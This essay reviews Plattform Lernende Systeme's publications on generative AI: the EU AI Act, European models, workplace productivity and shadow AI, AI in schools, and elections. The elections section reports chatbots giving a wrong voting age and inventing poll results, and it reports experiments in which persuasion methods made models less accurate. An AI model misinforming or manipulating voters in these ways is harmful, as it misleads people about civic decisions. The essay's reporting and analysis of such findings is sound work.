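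The platform expected this threshold to help European developers of smaller models. Training Teuken, for example, took an estimated 2.5 × 10^23 operations, one-fortieth of the threshold, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

The explainer's claim that open models with little or no risk are exempt from the Act is too broad. Developers of open general-purpose models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The summary is useful to a company that adapts an open model, since it is one of the few ways to find out what the model was trained on.

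Some of the platform's dates are also out of date. It announced that the bans would apply six months after the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve months and the regulation as a whole after two years. The first two dates held. In June 2026, however, the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and that other high-risk deadlines have moved to August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

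The company paper came out in April 2026, before these changes, but it wrongly dates the first binding rules to August 2025. The bans had applied since February 2025.

Members of the platform judge the law differently depending on where they work. Corina Apachiţe, who heads AI at the car supplier AUMOVIO, calls it a wake-up call and an opportunity in Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2025 progress report. She expects trustworthy products to have an advantage but warns that extra documentation could raise prices and slow development so much that a product is obsolete when production starts. The delay gives companies like hers more time but does not make the eventual requirements much lighter. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes this complaint, arguing that the changes are largely cosmetic and that Brussels has only gained time.

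Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth, defends the Act's focus on risky uses because that focus does not tie the law to any one technology. She also points out that American and Chinese developers cannot ignore the Act, since it covers any system sold or used in the EU, wherever it was trained.

### Does Europe need its own models?

Janal's point weakens one argument for separate European models, because foreign models must meet the same legal requirements. Another is weaker now that foreign developers such as Meta and Alibaba have released models anyone can download. A German company can run one of these on servers in Germany without sending any data to its developer.

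Cost is another objection. The 15 to 20 million euros in the 2023 paper would have paid for a model on the level of GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already on the market. To stay close to the leaders, Europe would have to pay again for every new generation, and the costs have risen.

Supporters of European models can answer that today's supply of open models depends on the decisions of a few foreign companies. A developer can't take back a model that others have downloaded, but it can keep the next one closed or release it on worse terms. Europe would then need people who know how to train a model, and they learn this by training one. Houdeau and colleagues warn that a model's answers depend on its "world view" and give China's DeepSeek as an example. Janal adds that large technology companies have often ignored European rules, so she wants both strict enforcement and a stronger European AI industry.

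This is a good argument for funding projects such as OpenGPT-X as a kind of insurance, but a poor one for a company choosing a weaker model because it is European. In the progress report, Claudia Eckert, the platform's co-chair, wants Germany to invest mainly in AI for particular fields where its industry already has expertise. That looks more achievable than building a German rival to the largest general models.

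For an individual company, freedom to decide mostly means being able to change supplier. Houdeau and colleagues sensibly suggest that firms store their knowledge in a form that does not depend on any one language model and connect AI tools as separate, replaceable modules. This costs far less than training a model and would work with a German, American or Chinese one.

The open data set fits this practical approach better than it fits the idea of a European champion. If anyone may use it, OpenAI and Alibaba can also use it to improve their models' German. German users would benefit, but European developers would gain no lead over them.

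## What the platform says about work, education and disinformation

The company paper covers the choice of a supplier, but most of it is about what happens once a firm has a model and its employees start using it. Members of three of Plattform Lernende Systeme's working groups (security and privacy, work and skills, and business models) wrote the paper and held two workshops for its main analyses. They first listed industries in which generative AI promised large efficiency gains and relief for staff. They saw the most potential in industrial production and software development, and added knowledge management because firms in every industry need it.

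They then drew up a SWOT table for each field. Because they chose promising fields, the analyses cannot show a firm where generative AI is not worth using. They make a more sobering point in a footnote than in the tables, conceding that conventional AI tools are usually good enough in all these areas too.

### The analysis of software development

Houdeau and colleagues say that generative AI speeds up coding and documentation and helps developers who are new to a program get started faster. The weaknesses they list include inefficient code, security holes, laborious debugging and a "flood" of code. The opportunities include lower costs and tools that let people who cannot program build simple software. The threats include a gradual loss of expertise, disputes over protected code that a model has reproduced, and high prices for foreign tools.

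The advice comes from matching these entries. For example, a firm that uses AI gains time but takes on security risks, so it should spend some of that time on security checks. It should also test new code automatically for vulnerabilities, poor quality and licence conflicts. To keep expertise in the firm, Houdeau and colleagues recommend mixed teams of experienced and junior developers and further training in software architecture. The advice is sensible, though a good head of software would probably have thought of most of it. One item pairs small models with small programs and large models with large ones, which is muddled because a large model can also write a short script well.

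The table lists some opposing effects, such as more attractive jobs (an opportunity) and greater time pressure (a weakness), without indicating which is larger. The paper addresses this problem with its most useful suggestion, that firms run their own experiments and measure which employees become faster, by how much, and whether they enjoy their work more.

Measuring matters because people misjudge their own speed. Houdeau and colleagues mention in passing *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by Becker and colleagues at the research group METR. They gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in software they knew well, and decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The result applies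 to experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools, and METR has since said that newer tools probably do speed developers up. But a firm that only asks its staff how much time they save could still get the wrong answer.

The paper also sketches four stages of automation. In the first, AI completes lines of code and helps find errors. In the second, it writes standard components; in the third, whole modules that developers only check; and in the fourth, complete software without a conventional development process. Houdeau and colleagues place the first stage at the "today" end of the scale and call the scenarios hypothetical. That was already too cautious in April 2026, when companies were using coding agents to write whole modules.

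### Efficiency and workload

Many firms introduce generative AI to increase efficiency and relieve their staff. Houdeau and colleagues warn that greater efficiency does not automatically reduce the strain on employees. Processes speed up, tasks become more tightly packed and new demands arise, such as checking what the model has written. They add that routine tasks people do well can be a relief. If software takes over easy emails and meeting minutes, only the difficult cases are left, and some employees may feel overwhelmed.

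According to the paper, language models make engineers who write technical specifications 5 to 15 per cent more efficient at the first stage of automation. Once software drafts parts of the document, the gain rises to 30 to 50 per cent and one person can do the work of two. Houdeau and colleagues give no source for these numbers, and the claim about doing the work of two fits only the top of the range. An engineer who saves 50 per cent of the time on each document can do the work of two, but one who saves 30 per cent does the work of about 1.4.

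Someone then has to decide whether the engineers work shorter hours, write more specifications or lose colleagues. The analysis of industrial production lists among the opportunities the great need for "rationalisation", which in German business language usually means doing the same work with fewer people.

*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a study from outside the platform, supports the warning about workload. Ranganathan and Ye followed an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. The employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. The study covered only one company, in an industry that is unusually keen on AI. In a much larger Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers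 to official records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but their recorded hours did not change noticeably. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so the savings may well be larger now.

In its 2025 brochure, Plattform Lernende Systeme claims that industrialisation and automation have rarely brought real relief. Over the long run this is wrong, since the average German working year has more than halved since 1870. Unions and labour laws, along with machines, had a large part in shortening it. That is a good argument for the brochure's recommendation that firms set up a joint body in which all the groups affected steer the introduction of AI. The brochure calls this approach promising but gives no results from firms that have tried it.

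For more on workload, the company paper refers to *KI in Unternehmen: Perspektiven auf den Kulturwandel* (2025), a paper on company culture by Neuburger and colleagues. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, it covers how AI changes innovation, communication and cooperation in a firm, and uses practical examples to show how managers can overcome employees' reservations and involve them. Houdeau and colleagues draw from it that a firm needs a culture open to AI before it introduces the technology, and that AI then changes the culture, for instance by making decisions faster and more democratic.

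That last hope is optimistic, because managers still decide whose opinion counts even when a model gives every employee quick access to the company's records. Treating reservations mainly as something to overcome is also a mistake, since an employee who expects AI to bring more work may be right.

### Unapproved tools and the nine recommendations

The company paper is more concrete about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval, often on their own devices. If someone pastes a customer file or a trade secret into a public chatbot, the data goes to an outside provider and the firm cannot get it back. Houdeau and colleagues stress that management, as well as the IT department, is legally responsible. They give no figures on how common the practice is.

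The second of the nine recommendations, and the most specific, is to provide approved tools and monitor how staff use AI. Providing approved tools should work better than a ban, because a good one removes the main reason for using a private tool. Monitoring is harder because it does not cover employees' own phones, and in Germany the works council has a say in any technical system that can monitor staff.

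The fifth recommendation matters most for workload. Firms should watch the balance between productivity and quality, and should not save time by skipping necessary checks on the model's output. Houdeau and colleagues do not say how much checking is necessary, which is the difficult part, since thorough checking can use up the time saved. The sixth adds familiar security measures such as automatic software updates and a second login step. Most of the others, such as establishing a responsible AI culture and complying with the law, are too general for a manager to act on.

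### Schools, universities and AI skills

Between early 2023 and mid-2026, Plattform Lernende Systeme announced no white paper devoted to generative AI in schools or universities. It has published much less on education than on work, and mentions universities only in passing. The closest it has come is a 2026 overview of AI in children's lives, written by a media ethicist, a professor of law and economics and an employee of Deutsche Telekom.

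In *KI und Kinder*, Heesen, Heine and Hüngsberg (2026) want AI literacy to become an educational goal. They want pupils to know how the technology works, think about its ethics, question its answers and use it to support their own learning, for example to clear up something they don't understand. They hope this will make education fairer, because a chatbot can help a child whose parents cannot. But they also see a risk that AI will widen the gap, because children with more support at home will probably use such tools better.

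Heesen and colleagues give the example of the Digitale Drehtür ("digital revolving door"), an online programme open only to pupils at registered partner schools. Pupils fill in a questionnaire and receive suggestions for courses that suit their interests. This is personalised learning, but Heesen and colleagues report no results from it and describe no use of generative AI, so the example does not show which of the outcomes above will happen.

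On learning, Heesen and colleagues worry most that pupils will leave the thinking to AI. They cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) by Kosmyna and colleagues, which found that people who wrote with AI showed less brain activity and remembered less of their text. In the study, 54 participants wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or without help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 chatbot users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. But the participants were adults aged 18 to 39, so the study provides little evidence about how children learn to read and write.

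A school experiment offers better evidence. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand secondary pupils in Turkey practise mathematics with or without AI. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in an exam where nobody could use it. Other pupils had a chatbot that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. They did far better in practice than pupils without AI and about as well in the exam.

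Wider research weakly supports this. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

This makes the design of the tool at least as important as the pupil's AI literacy. In its 2025 brochure, Plattform Lernende Systeme calls for a balance between what users have to learn and how developers build the technology. The skills it lists are more conventional: writing a good prompt, judging the answer and deciding when using AI makes sense. Judging the answer is the hardest, because it depends on knowing the subject. A pupil who has never learned about the French Revolution has little chance of spotting a plausible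 mistake about it, however much the school has taught about hallucination.

On age limits, Heesen and colleagues mostly describe the problem. UNESCO recommends 13 as the minimum age for tools such as ChatGPT, but providers generally rely on the age that users enter. Reliable checks could require more personal data, and Heesen and colleagues leave open whether Germany should rate chatbots by age as it does films and computer games. Heine is blunter in an interview that Plattform Lernende Systeme titled with a quotation from it, *The risk of addiction is far greater than in adults*.

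A government-appointed commission on protecting children in digital media has made more practical proposals. Its August 2026 recommendations, published by the federal ministry for education and families (BMBFSFJ, 2026), include an "AI Seepferdchen" for a basic understanding of the technology. The Seepferdchen, or seahorse, is the first swimming badge German children can earn. The commission also wants schools to have a trained contact person for pupils' problems with digital media.

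For adults, the platform concentrates on training at work. Since February 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide or operate AI systems to train their staff. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI expertise*, Uta Wilkens, a professor of work and human resources in Bochum, names critical thinking and an understanding of AI's effects as the crucial skills. The video interview on AI skills that idw announced in November 2026 is also about how people can prepare for the changes AI brings. None of this material includes a test of whether a particular kind of training works.

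### Elections and deepfakes

In the research paper, Löser and Tresp left disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people) to later publications. The applications paper also postponed discussing the effects on society. The platform had already published a paper on the media in early 2023, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* by Heesen and colleagues, but it was mainly about newsrooms. According to the platform's summary, AI can take over some of the work of researching, producing and distributing news, which leaves journalists more time for demanding work. As with the engineers, whether they get to do that work depends on how publishers use the time saved.

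The platform published its promised white paper on disinformation, *KI im Superwahljahr 2024*, in July 2024. By then it had become more worried. In 2021 its experts had concluded that AI hardly threatened elections and offered more opportunities than risks, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *More opportunities than threats*. In the white paper, Bieber, Heesen and colleagues update that work for generative AI and distinguish between chatbots that mislead voters by accident and people who use AI to deceive them.

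The platform's best example of accidental misinformation is an answer it got from ChatGPT in April 2024. It had asked whether someone living in Germany and born on 8 May 2008 could vote in the European election on 9 June. ChatGPT worked out correctly that the person would be 16, but gave the voting age as 18. That was the age at earlier European elections, but Germany had since lowered it to 16. A first-time voter who believed the answer might not have voted.

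One conversation with GPT-3.5, already an old model, cannot show how often this happened. But the research outlet Correctiv also found wrong or inaccurate political information in answers from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Before the 2023 state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found that a chatbot assigned leading candidates in Hesse to the wrong party and invented poll results. Bieber and colleagues add that people tend to trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and may not look any further.

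They also describe a legitimate use. In the United States, an AI voice named Ashley phoned thousands of voters for the congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels. It could hold conversations in 20 languages and said at the start of each call that it was an AI. Such calls will hardly matter in Germany, where advertisers may not phone people without their prior consent.

Bieber and colleagues found no conclusive studies of how deepfakes affect voters. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI and democratic elections* nevertheless calls for action, on the grounds that even attempted disinformation undermines trust in democratic institutions. This is plausible, but it is also a claim about effects on people, so it needs evidence as much as the claim that deepfakes change votes.

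Other German bodies report harms that do not depend on the result of an election. The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) argues that deepfakes already shaped campaign debates in 2024 and deepened polarisation, because people are especially likely to believe a fake that matches their convictions. It sees a particular danger in local politics, where fewer people are available to detect and correct deepfakes. TAB (2024), the office that advises the German parliament on technology, reports that the federal government obtained an injunction from a Berlin court over an AI-generated video. An injunction can stop a known publisher, but it is much less useful against an anonymous account abroad.

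### Labels, proof of origin and media education

The platform's main remedies are labels on AI-generated content, proof of where content comes from, and better media education. The 2025 brochure recommends that AI-generated content always be labelled. It gives as a model example a fake John F. Kennedy speech that researchers in Darmstadt made for teaching and labelled as artificial.

The Kennedy video is the easy case, because its makers did not want to deceive anybody. Viewers can also learn from a label how a video was made, but not whether it is true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of labels on nearly 5,000 people. Participants considered labeled headlines less accurate whether they were true or false, and even when a human had written them. Labels could therefore harm newspapers more than propagandists if newspapers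 label honestly and propagandists do not.

Proof of origin could avoid this by attaching to pictures and videos, including genuine ones, a record of how they were made, but it works only if viewers see the record. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The standard itself was not the obstacle, so a rule requiring platforms to keep and display the record would probably achieve more than another appeal to users.

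Heesen relies less on technology, arguing in an interview published by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft that fair elections must not depend on individual technologies in the short term. She wants good journalism and independent, varied media that can identify and correct fakes, along with media education and citizens who check content before sharing it. These measures are slow and hard to test, but they also address lies made without AI. They would do the most good in local politics, where bpb sees the greatest danger and many newspapers have cut back.

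The brochure offers no specific remedy for one further risk, that people may form their political opinions less in public and more in private conversations with chatbots. This shift is related to the "democracy simulation" that Neuberger warned of in 2023. A label doesn't help here, because users already know that they are talking to a machine. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. Because nobody else sees such conversations, journalists can't correct false statements made in them.
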